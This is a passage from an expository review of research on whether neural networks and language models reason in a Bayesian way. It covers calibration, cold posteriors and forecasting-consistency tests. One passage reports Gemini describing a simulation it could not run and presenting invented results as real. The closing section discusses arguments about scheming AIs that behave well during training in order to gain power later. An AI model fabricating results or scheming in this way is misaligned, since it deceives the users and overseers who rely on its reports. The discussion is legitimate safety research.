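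This evidence is weak because it rests on only three controls. Even if random groups passed at the same rate as the candidates, all three controls would fail about 23% of the time. Steering also supported the interpretation in only one group, and one random group scored almost as well on steering. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary and notes that nobody has the labelled data needed to confirm that the shapes represent beliefs.

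A more direct approach is to prompt a language model with data from a known process. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2, a small general-purpose model, long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its forecasts closely matched the curve. Its activations lay on curved surfaces that varied smoothly with the mean and spread of the numbers. Steering the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 made the forecasts too spread out, because the line left the surface. Steering along the surface mostly avoided this.

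Llama-3.2 clearly represents something about the source of the numbers, but it did not update like a standard Bayesian observer that assumes the source never changes. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the researchers switched to numbers with a mean of 700. Such an observer would average all the numbers and, 100 numbers after the switch, would still expect a mean of about 336. Llama-3.2 moved to the new mean much faster.

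That could be a failure to follow Bayes' rule, or correct updating from a prior in which sources sometimes change. The second possibility is plausible for a model trained on human writing, where the subject often shifts, but the experiment can't separate the two because nobody knows the model's prior. The small networks are easier to judge because their designers chose the prior and then trained and tested them on the same process. Their success shows that ordinary training can teach transformers to carry out Bayesian updating, but not which prior a general-purpose model has learned or whether that prior suits a user's question.

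## Tests of whether general language models follow Bayes' rule

Nobody knows the prior of a general-purpose language model, but researchers can still test whether its forecasts follow Bayes' rule. Some tests look for properties that Bayesian predictions must have under any prior. Others state a prior in the prompt and compare the model's answer with the exact posterior.

### Three tests that don't require a known prior

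Exchangeability means that the order of independent evidence doesn't matter. If a coin's bias never changes, two heads followed by a tail are as informative as a tail followed by two heads, so a forecaster should make the same prediction after either. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses de Finetti's theorem to connect this property to Bayes' rule. Under mild conditions, a forecaster's predictions are exchangeable if and only if they match those of a Bayesian who has some prior and assumes a single fixed source. A model whose predictions were always exchangeable would therefore have an implicit prior, even if nobody could write it down.

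The martingale test requires a forecaster's present forecast to equal the average of its possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. A forecaster who expects to become more confident on average should already be more confident. For example, someone who starts with every coin bias equally likely gives the next flip a 0.8 probability of heads after seeing three heads. Another head would raise this to 5/6, and a tail would lower it to 4/6. The weighted average is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8, which equals the present forecast.

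Falck and colleagues applied the martingale test to a language model by having it generate further observations from the data it was given. These observations contain no new information, so the model's forecasts shouldn't drift in one direction as it adds them to the data. Drift would matter if, for example, a drug company stopped a trial of 100 patients halfway and used a model to fill in the other 50 results.

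Both tests assume that the source never changes. A forecaster whose prior allows for changes, which was one possible explanation of Llama-3.2's behaviour, should give recent tosses more weight. After a run of heads, its forecasts should also be closer to 0.5 for distant tosses than for the next one. It would fail both tests while following Bayes' rule exactly. A failure therefore rules out Bayesian updating with a prior that assumes a fixed source, but not with every prior.

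A Dutch book is a set of bets that exploits inconsistent probabilities to guarantee a loss. Filbry and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B when exactly one of them will happen. This person should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and $0.50 for a similar ticket on B. Together, the tickets cost $1.10 and always pay $1, so the buyer loses $0.10. Passing this test requires consistent probabilities but no learning from evidence. Someone who gave heads and tails 0.5 each forever, even after 1,000 heads in a row, would pass.

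### Coin tosses and the order of examples

Falck and colleagues tested models that are several generations old, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In one experiment, each model saw 50 coin tosses and then generated 25 or 100 more. Over 25 tosses, most models' forecasts stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster. The main exception was GPT-4, on two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with written records of symptoms and diagnoses.

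The researchers also measured how quickly uncertainty shrank as the models saw more data. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and at closer to that rate in Mistral and the largest GPT-3. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is fair if "Bayesian" means following the rule exactly. But a model that lapses only occasionally is almost certain to fail at some point in a long enough sequence, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong on each toss, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100.

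Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples changes a model's forecasts, and measure how much this reduces accuracy. Suppose the correct Bayesian forecast is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 when it reads the examples in one order and 0.8 in another. The forecasts average to 0.7, but each is off by 0.1. Using one of the two orders, chosen at random, adds about 0.036 bits to the expected log loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected error from a single order equals the error of the averaged forecast plus the extra error from not averaging.

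After seeing 256 coin tosses, two Qwen2.5 models had expected log losses only 0.020 and 0.011 bits above the Bayesian minimum. But after that many tosses, the Bayesian forecast nearly equals the observed frequency of heads, so these scores can't show which one a model is closer to.

Chlon and colleagues therefore also tested shorter sequences. After a single example with four possible symbols, the models' averaged forecasts were more than 3 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the plain frequencies. Plain frequencies are a weak comparison because they give no probability to symbols that haven't appeared yet. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers replaced plain frequencies with a simple rule that adds one to every count. That rule is itself Bayesian, and for coins it gives the same forecast as a prior that treats every bias as equally likely. The models therefore made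 sensible allowances for small samples, but we can't tell from this result whether they did so by updating probabilities for different sources.

The sensitivity to order seems to come from the information a transformer receives about each word's position. Small transformers trained without this information gave the same forecast for every order. When the researchers reset the position numbers within each example in a Qwen model, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21. The same change made performance much worse on a task in which the first example had a special meaning, so developers can't simply remove the information.

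In practice, using only one order of the examples can make little difference to accuracy. Chlon and colleagues gave a model 1,200 exam questions, each with eight solved examples in 16 different orders. Averaging the model's forecasts over the orders raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could easily be chance. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of Bayesian ideas in machine learning, describes language models as only partially passing the exchangeability and martingale tests.

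### Inconsistent answers to forecasting questions

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues published a broader set of tests that included newer models. They first tested for Dutch books, using three kinds of questions about real future events: pairs about an event and its opposite, series with different thresholds for the same quantity, and pairs that described one event in two ways. They used ten sets of each kind.

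When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, the answers often conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election, and someone who was not a Democrat 55%. It gave Nvidia's share price an 80% chance of closing below $150 on some day in 2026, but a 90% chance of closing below $140, even though any price below $140 is also below $150. For almost every model and kind of question, more than half of the sets contained an inconsistency.

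Within a single chat, only 10% of Gemini's sets and one of the 30 sets for Gemma 4, an open model from Google, were inconsistent. With its earlier answer of 50% in the chat, a model can easily answer 50% to the opposite question, which makes the answers consistent but doesn't improve the first one.

The difference between separate chats and a single one may also exaggerate how confused the models were. Filbry and colleagues used a setting that adds randomness to the answers, so a model could answer the same question with 50% in one chat and 55% in another. They counted any inconsistency, however small. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who combines probabilities from many separate conversations.

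### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested whether models update by Bayes' rule. In a game of twenty questions, a model had to identify a hidden animal from the answers to its yes-or-no questions. Nobody knows the correct probability that an otter "lives in the sea", so the researchers used the model's own estimates as the likelihoods. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 if the animal is a seal, and 0.3 and 0.1 if it is an otter. Multiplying gives 0.54 for the seal and 0.03 for the otter, so if the two animals were equally likely at first, the seal's posterior probability is 0.54/0.57, or about 95%. If the model instead gives the seal 70% after both answers, it is inconsistent with its own estimates.

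The other test used invented worlds, each with eight kinds of protein and six laboratory experiments. The prompt stated the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret the results, so there was a correct posterior. Because the proteins were fictional, models could not rely on facts learned in training.

A smaller example had four proteins with equal prior probabilities and one experiment, which gave a result of −1.4657. The prompt's bell curve for Xylocorein has a density of 0.354 at this result, compared with 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. Because the priors were equal, dividing each density by the total gives the posterior probabilities, which are 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Gemma 4 gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer immediately, and 0.967 and 0.033 when it could write out its reasoning first.

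The full experiments followed the same pattern. Filbry and colleagues measured error as the KL divergence from the exact posterior, which becomes very large when a model nearly rules out something that is still plausible. Without reasoning, all five models in the main comparison soon had large errors in both games. On average, they eventually gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments did. Stronger models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while weaker ones did little better than guessing.

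Reasoning greatly reduced the errors in the three models that supported it. In the protein worlds, their divergence from the exact posterior was close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining mistakes were mainly arithmetic errors or answers cut off before the calculation was finished. The models also wrote thousands of words rechecking results that were already right. In twenty questions, Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

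#### When there is no formula for the answer

In a harder version of the protein worlds, the hidden properties of each protein affected one another in complicated ways, so no formula gave the posterior. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many random sets of hidden properties for each protein, calculates how likely each set makes the observed results, and averages these likelihoods.

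Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, so it described the procedure and presented invented results as real. When told not to simulate, it instead ruled out two proteins that were still plausible. That is a serious mistake in a long investigation, since Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein.

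| Invented protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 26.6% | 84.7% | 0% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 14.8% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 21.4% | 0.8% | 45.4% |
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 37.2% | 10.2% | 54.6% |

The reference posterior also came from a simulation, so the small differences in the code column are probably sampling noise. Across all the hard problems, running code brought Gemini's error close to zero and made it as successful as the Bayesian program.

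This is strong evidence that a language model with the right tools can solve a difficult Bayesian problem. But the prompt supplied the prior and described how every experiment worked. A scientist usually has to decide which hypotheses to consider and how likely the data would be under each one, and this work didn't test whether a model can do that well.

#### Whether models need a separate Bayesian controller

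Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers shouldn't rely on language models to update like Bayesians. They propose a separate controller that tracks a few important probabilities, such as the chance that a piece of code will pass its tests. The controller would call another model or tool only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

Filbry and colleagues tested whether BED-LLM, a system of this general kind, still helps at twenty questions. It prompts the language model only for small judgements and combines them outside the model. With three recent reasoning models, BED-LLM had no consistent advantage over a prompt that told the model to carry out the whole procedure itself.

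But twenty questions is a short game, and Papamarkou and colleagues expect a controller to matter most in long tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Filbry and colleagues also recommend keeping an explicit record of a model's probabilities, because its answers in separate chats can conflict. The two groups disagree more about whether the model can be trusted to update this record than about whether to keep one.

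### Training models to copy a Bayesian assistant

Another approach is to train a model to make Bayesian predictions without writing out the calculation. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated travel assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. Flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. Each user had one of 624 possible sets of preferences, which the assistant had to infer from the user's choices.

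For comparison, the researchers wrote a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which started with all 624 possibilities equally likely and updated their probabilities after each choice. It picked the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Eight ordinary language models reached 37% to 58% after five rounds, and most had improved little since the first. People reached 47% on a smaller set of users. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often relied on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

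Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of three of the smaller models, one on the users' true choices and the other on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes.

| Accuracy after five rounds | No extra training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 38% | 62% | 75% |
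| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations works better than training on the user's true choices, even though the recommendations are sometimes wrong. This is probably because the recommendations depend only on the evidence so far, which makes them easier to learn from a limited number of examples. The models were trained on only ten conversations for each set of preferences, and in the early rounds the true choice often depends on preferences that the user hasn't revealed, so it can't be fully predicted from the conversation. With unlimited data, training on true choices should also lead to Bayesian forecasts, for the same reason that training on coin tosses does.

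Models trained on the Bayesian Assistant also improved at recommending hotels and real products from an online shop. This suggests they learned something more general than facts about flights.

#### Looking inside the trained models

Two models can arrive at the same recommendation in different ways, so Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined the activations of Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma 2. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with the Assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices and 33% for guessing. Changing the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly affect either version, so both passed a form of the exchangeability test on this task.

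A model can choose the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant but assign it a different probability. Both trained versions gave their chosen flight a probability of more than 0.7 on average, while the Bayesian Assistant's choice rule gave its top-ranked flight only 0.46.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to look for the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user, such as how likely the user was to prefer cheap flights. The probes recovered these beliefs from the middle layers of both trained versions, but only poorly from the original model. Just before the last round, the average KL divergence from the correct beliefs was 0.25 for the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant and 0.40 for the one trained on true choices. Assigning equal probability to every preference would have given a divergence above 0.6.

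A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also tried changing the model's beliefs. They averaged activations from 500 conversations that strongly suggested a particular preference, such as for low prices, and blended the average into the model's activations in a new conversation. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when, and only when, the Bayesian Assistant's would have. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant scored 0.77 on this test, while the version trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. Adding a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect.

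Finally, the researchers swapped beliefs between the two versions. Activations from the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant raised the other version's score from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-trained version's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs helped but did not close the gap, which suggests that the versions also differed in how they used those beliefs.

A separate calculation supports this. The researchers used the Bayesian Assistant's formula to turn the beliefs that the probes had found into recommendations. Agreement rose only from 84% to 86% for the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant, but it rose from 69% to 78% for the version trained on true choices, so the latter contained useful information that it was not fully using.

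The researchers chose which layers and words to change based on what worked well for the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant, so the other version might have scored higher with different choices. It is unclear how either version updates its beliefs. Preventing the better version from combining information across the whole conversation at once substantially reduced its agreement, as did preventing it from updating round by round, but the first restriction had the larger effect. This resembles the behavior of the small transformers whose attention processed all the earlier symbols together.

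### Calculating a posterior and predicting with one

A correct calculation is not evidence that a model's ordinary predictions are Bayesian. Gemma 4 got 0.967 for the Xylocorein question when it applied Bayes' rule in writing, but its immediate prediction was 0.643. When Gemini used Python, the program rather than the model did the updating. The flight models are better evidence about ordinary predictions because they answered without a written calculation, but they needed special training and learned to copy recommendations rather than exact probabilities.

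A model can also calculate a probability correctly and then make a choice that doesn't fit it. If failing to treat a sick patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one, the best policy is to treat anyone whose chance of being sick is above 20%. A model that reports a 30% chance and recommends no treatment has made a recommendation inconsistent with its own estimate.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured these two kinds of error separately. They gave models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. In separate prompts, they told the models the penalty for each mistake and asked them to choose an action. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors of either kind when they could reason. As the cases became more complicated,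 most of the models' losses came from wrong probabilities.

Some of those probabilities may have been reasonable for a model that didn't know how the outcomes were generated. The researchers based the outcomes on the number of features present in each case, but didn't tell the models this. The errors were smaller when the researchers scored the answers as if it mattered which features were present. Even in a carefully designed test, a model can appear to update badly because it started from different assumptions.

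Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the prompt stated the correct probability. Sun and colleagues also trained models on each skill separately. Training on probabilities did not reliably improve choices, and training on choices improved choices but did not make the stated probabilities more accurate.

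## Whether the expected benefits of a Bayesian posterior appear

A single network drawn from a posterior should usually favor simple explanations, as the posterior does. Wilson argues that calibrated uncertainty, accurate predictions and lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs depend mostly on averaging over many networks, but ordinary training produces only one.

Suppose every poisonous mushroom in a training set is red and spotted, and every edible one is brown and plain. One network learns to judge by colour and another by spots. Both fit the data perfectly, and the posterior gives each a probability of one half. Someone then finds a red mushroom without spots.

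| Forecaster | Probability that the mushroom is poisonous |
|---|---|
| Network that judges by colour | 0.99 |
| Network that judges by spots | 0.01 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 |

A person who sees the average will leave the mushroom alone, but a person who sees only one of the networks, chosen at random, will get a confident answer, and half the time that answer will be "safe". Whether or not the mushroom is poisonous, the average has a log loss of 0.69, while the randomly chosen network has an expected log loss of 2.31.

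Averaging helps here because the networks disagree. Another network that judged by colour would add almost nothing. Wilson points out that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is correct. If the truth is a combination of several, the average can get worse as data accumulate, because the posterior concentrates on one of them.

### Calibration in image classifiers

Researchers often measure honest uncertainty with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

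ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub>/n) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|,

where n<sub>m</sub> is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

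Forecasts can have a low calibration error without being useful. If 30% of a clinic's patients are ill, a doctor who tells every patient that their risk is 30% is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't distinguish the sick from the healthy.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one. The small network's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the larger network was more accurate but much too confident.

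They attribute this to what happens late in training, when a network already classifies almost every training image correctly but can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during this stage, but the network's probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by log loss.

Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, often worked best. It divides all the network's scores by one number, chosen using images the network did not train on. If two categories have scores of 4 and 0, the network gives the first a probability of 98%. Dividing both scores by 2 reduces this to 88% without changing the network's answer. This correction involves no posterior over weights, so good calibration is not evidence that a network has one.

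### Language models before and after tuning

Language models are often well calibrated after their main training on text, when they are called base models. Developers then tune them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact words. They asked the model the same question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the answers meant "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%.

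In more than 650 experiments with models of many sizes, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many tuned models were overconfident. Preference training, which rewards a model for favouring one answer over another, may be a cause. In a comparison of three versions of one model, the base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version that had also been through preference training.

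Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute good calibration to minimising log loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce the loss. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. They proved part of this argument and conjectured the rest. The argument also suggests why image classifiers and language models differ in calibration. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text rises, whereas developers of classifiers often train for longer to improve accuracy.

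This supports the label-probability sense of "Bayesian" and requires no posterior over weights. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, a report of a 2024 seminar by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Laurence Aitchison argued for a closer connection. He argued that the standard training objective is equivalent to Bayesian averaging if a model sees each example only once. Even if he is right about the objective, a particular network may fall short of it, and the argument doesn't cover repeated examples.

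*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. A wrong answer counted as a confident error if the model gave the answer's words an average probability of at least 95%.

| Model | ECE before tuning | ECE after tuning | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
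| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

LLaMA's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%, yet the share of its answers with at least 95% confidence rose from about 6% to 25%. Some of this rise may reflect more predictable wording, because the confidence measure uses word probabilities. But when Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to the questions that the tuned models had confidently answered wrong, 68% of the errors persisted. Nakkiran and colleagues also found overconfidence, using a measure that doesn't depend on wording.

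Chat formatting accounts for part of tuned models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in the chat format, where answers often begin with words such as "Certainly". When Huang and colleagues removed the formatting in three model families, confident errors became less common but were still 4 to 14 times as frequent as in the base models.

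Incentives may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. When Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training could push one answer's score above another's, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with standard preference training.

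### Cold posteriors

A fairer test of Bayesian averaging is to sample many networks from the posterior and average their predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues did this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), using SGD with added noise. They also varied the temperature T by raising each posterior probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling.

The true posterior has a temperature of 1. Any lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which favours the most probable weights more strongly, as if each piece of evidence had been observed several times. In the example of the drawer of coins, three heads gave the bent coin a posterior probability of 0.593. This rises to 0.680 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.977 at 0.1.

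According to Bayesian theory, an observer with the right prior and likelihood can't expect to gain from sharpening the posterior with a temperature below 1. But when Wenzel and colleagues classified small colour photographs, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved both accuracy and log loss. At a temperature of 1, the average over the posterior did worse than a single network trained with SGD. Results were similar for film reviews, where the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

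The researchers tested whether their sampling method, the likelihood or the prior caused the effect. On small artificial problems where the prior was correct by design, their sampler agreed with a more exact one, and a temperature of 1 was best. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect on real data.

The prior looked more suspicious. When they drew random weights for the photograph classifier, a typical network assigned nearly every photograph to the same few categories. This is compatible with simplicity bias, since giving every photograph the same label is about as simple as a function can be, but it is a poor starting belief about photographs. Widening or narrowing the distribution of random weights did not fix this.

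### Sampling the posterior at great cost

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a more exact method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It simulates a particle sliding over the loss surface, computes every slope from the full dataset, and rejects some moves to correct for errors in the simulation. They ran it on 512 specialised processors. For one set of photographs, the calculation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, compared with 200 for Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network.

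At a temperature of 1, averages over the sampled networks were more accurate and had lower log loss than single SGD networks on photographs and film reviews. They also beat averages of 50 separately trained networks. They were better calibrated than SGD on photographs, and about as well calibrated as the other averaging methods.

The individual samples support Wilson's point about averaging. For some photographs, some sampled networks gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that nearly every sampled network may be highly overconfident even though their average is well calibrated. If so, even a training method that drew perfectly from this posterior would produce an overconfident network.

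#### Unfamiliar inputs

Caution on unfamiliar inputs includes two abilities. One is noticing that an input doesn't belong to any known category. Izmailov and colleagues showed their photograph classifier pictures of house numbers and tested whether it was less confident on these than on ordinary test photographs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the Bayesian average scored 0.88 and the average of separately trained networks scored 0.85. A method designed for the task scored 0.99.

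The other ability is answering well when familiar inputs look different. The researchers added noise, blur and other damage to the test photographs. The Bayesian average was the least robust of the methods they compared, and on severely damaged photographs even a single network trained with SGD did better. Lowering the temperature made the Bayesian average more robust.

A correct posterior can fail in this way when the training data leave some weights undetermined. Suppose one corner of every training photograph is black, with pixel values of zero. The weights attached to those pixels then have no effect on the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens that corner in a new photograph, these random weights disturb the output. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have shrunk them towards zero.

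The result may also partly reflect imperfect sampling. Izmailov and colleagues ran the sampler from three starting points, and *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that accuracy on some kinds of damage differed by up to 8% between the runs. Runs that had fully explored the same posterior should have agreed more closely. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a closer approximation to the posterior will be safer when conditions change.

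#### Why a cold posterior can predict better

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, such as mirror images. The extra copies amount to extra evidence, so they may justify a sharper posterior. When Izmailov and colleagues turned off augmentation in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared for photographs.

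Augmentation can't explain why cooling helped on the film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling didn't improve accuracy or log loss on the reviews either, but they had changed both the sampler and the spread of the prior. Arbel and colleagues report that accounting for augmentation does not entirely remove the benefit of cooling in some models, and that priors that make very large weights more likely can reduce it.

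Another explanation for the cold posterior effect is that the labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) models how people select and label data, and in this model each example counts more than once. If three people had to agree that a photograph showed a cat before it entered the dataset, the label counts as three observations. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 should then receive a likelihood of 0.8³ = 0.512 for that photograph. As Aitchison's theory predicted, adding noise to the labels made the effect disappear and eventually reverse.

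*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it doesn't follow the data closely enough. Cooling helps because it gives the data more influence.

The effect of cooling also depends on the method of approximation. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared several methods that need relatively little compute on three image datasets, without augmentation. Switching among four common kinds of prior made little difference. Cooling strongly helped methods that represent each weight with an independent bell curve, while methods that maintain a group of separate networks were much less sensitive to temperature. The paper tested only simple priors with fixed settings, so a prior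 designed for images might have mattered more.

These explanations are compatible, because cold posteriors can have several causes. Under any of them, the fact that a network approximates a posterior is a weaker reason to trust its predictions. A posterior is only as good as its prior and likelihood, and people choose both for neural networks largely for convenience.

### Ensembles as approximate averaging

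A deep ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks. In the mushroom example, an ensemble of ten might contain six networks that classify by colour and four that classify by spots. It would give the red, plain mushroom a 60% chance of being poisonous, which is a reasonable warning but requires ten training runs.

If SGD finds each function about as often as posterior sampling does, as in the experiment on handwritten digits, an ensemble directly estimates the Bayesian average. In *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Wilson and Izmailov (2021) defend ensembles without relying on this match. They argue that, with perhaps 10 to 100 networks, the best estimate of this average comes from good solutions that differ from one another, whether or not they are random draws from the posterior. Many methods called "Bayesian" explore the area around only one solution, where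 the networks make similar predictions.

The compute-intensive sampling experiment supports ensembles. Their predictions were closer to the experiment's than those of one standard Bayesian approximation, and about as close as those of SGD with added noise. Cheng and colleagues also recommend trying ensemble-based methods first. In their experiments, groups of networks trained to differ from one another often matched or beat ordinary SGD.

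Even so, approximating the posterior can't be the only reason ensembles work, because they handled damaged photographs better than the much closer approximation did. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that ensembles can outperform exact Bayesian averaging when training and test data differ. Someone who wants robust predictions should therefore test for robustness directly instead of measuring how closely a method approximates the posterior.

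Researchers in the field now make more modest claims for Bayesian methods. Fortuin and colleagues' seminar report says that these methods frequently fall short in practice, and that researchers often overlook simpler ways to estimate uncertainty. Participants saw a more distinctive benefit in being able to update a model on new data without retraining it from scratch.

### Counting arguments about scheming

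The Bayesian view of training also appears in a dispute about AI safety. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training because it has some other long-term aim and expects good behaviour to help it gain power later. One argument it considers is that almost any long-term aim could motivate a schemer, whereas a model that sincerely wants to do its task needs a fairly specific aim. If many more schemers than sincere models would score well, training might be expected to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the large number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously.

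Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, since the great majority of functions that fit the training data fail on new data. Networks do generalise, and the sampling experiments suggest that even randomly drawn networks that fit the data often do. The number of possible functions is therefore a poor guide to which one training will find.

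Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objected that the argument should count programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. Memorising arbitrary labels takes a lot of information, so networks that do it take up little of the space of possible weights. A schemer might need much less information, because it can work out how to behave from a simple aim and an understanding of its situation. On this view, the argument about scheming isn't refuted just because the argument about memorisation fails.

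Whether a sincere or a scheming function is more likely depends on how much of the space of weights each function fills, as well as on how many functions of each kind there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sincere function and 10,000 scheming functions fit the training data, and that the sincere function fills 10<sup>−20</sup> of the space. If each scheming function fills 10<sup>−26</sup>, together they fill 10<sup>−22</sup>, and the sincere function is 100 times as likely as all of them combined. If each fills 10<sup>−22</sup>, together they fill 10<sup>−18</sup>, and their combined likelihood is 100 times that of the sincere function.

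Belrose and Pope are right that counting functions doesn't show how likely training is to produce a schemer. The sampling results show that the relevant quantity is volume in parameter space, but not that schemers are rare. A forecast based on volumes would require the sampling sense of "Bayesian" to hold for the training of advanced language models, as well as estimates of the volumes of sincere and scheming solutions. The existing evidence doesn't establish the first or provide the second. It comes mostly from small classifiers trained from random weights, while developers usually shape a language model's behaviour by further training a pretrained model.

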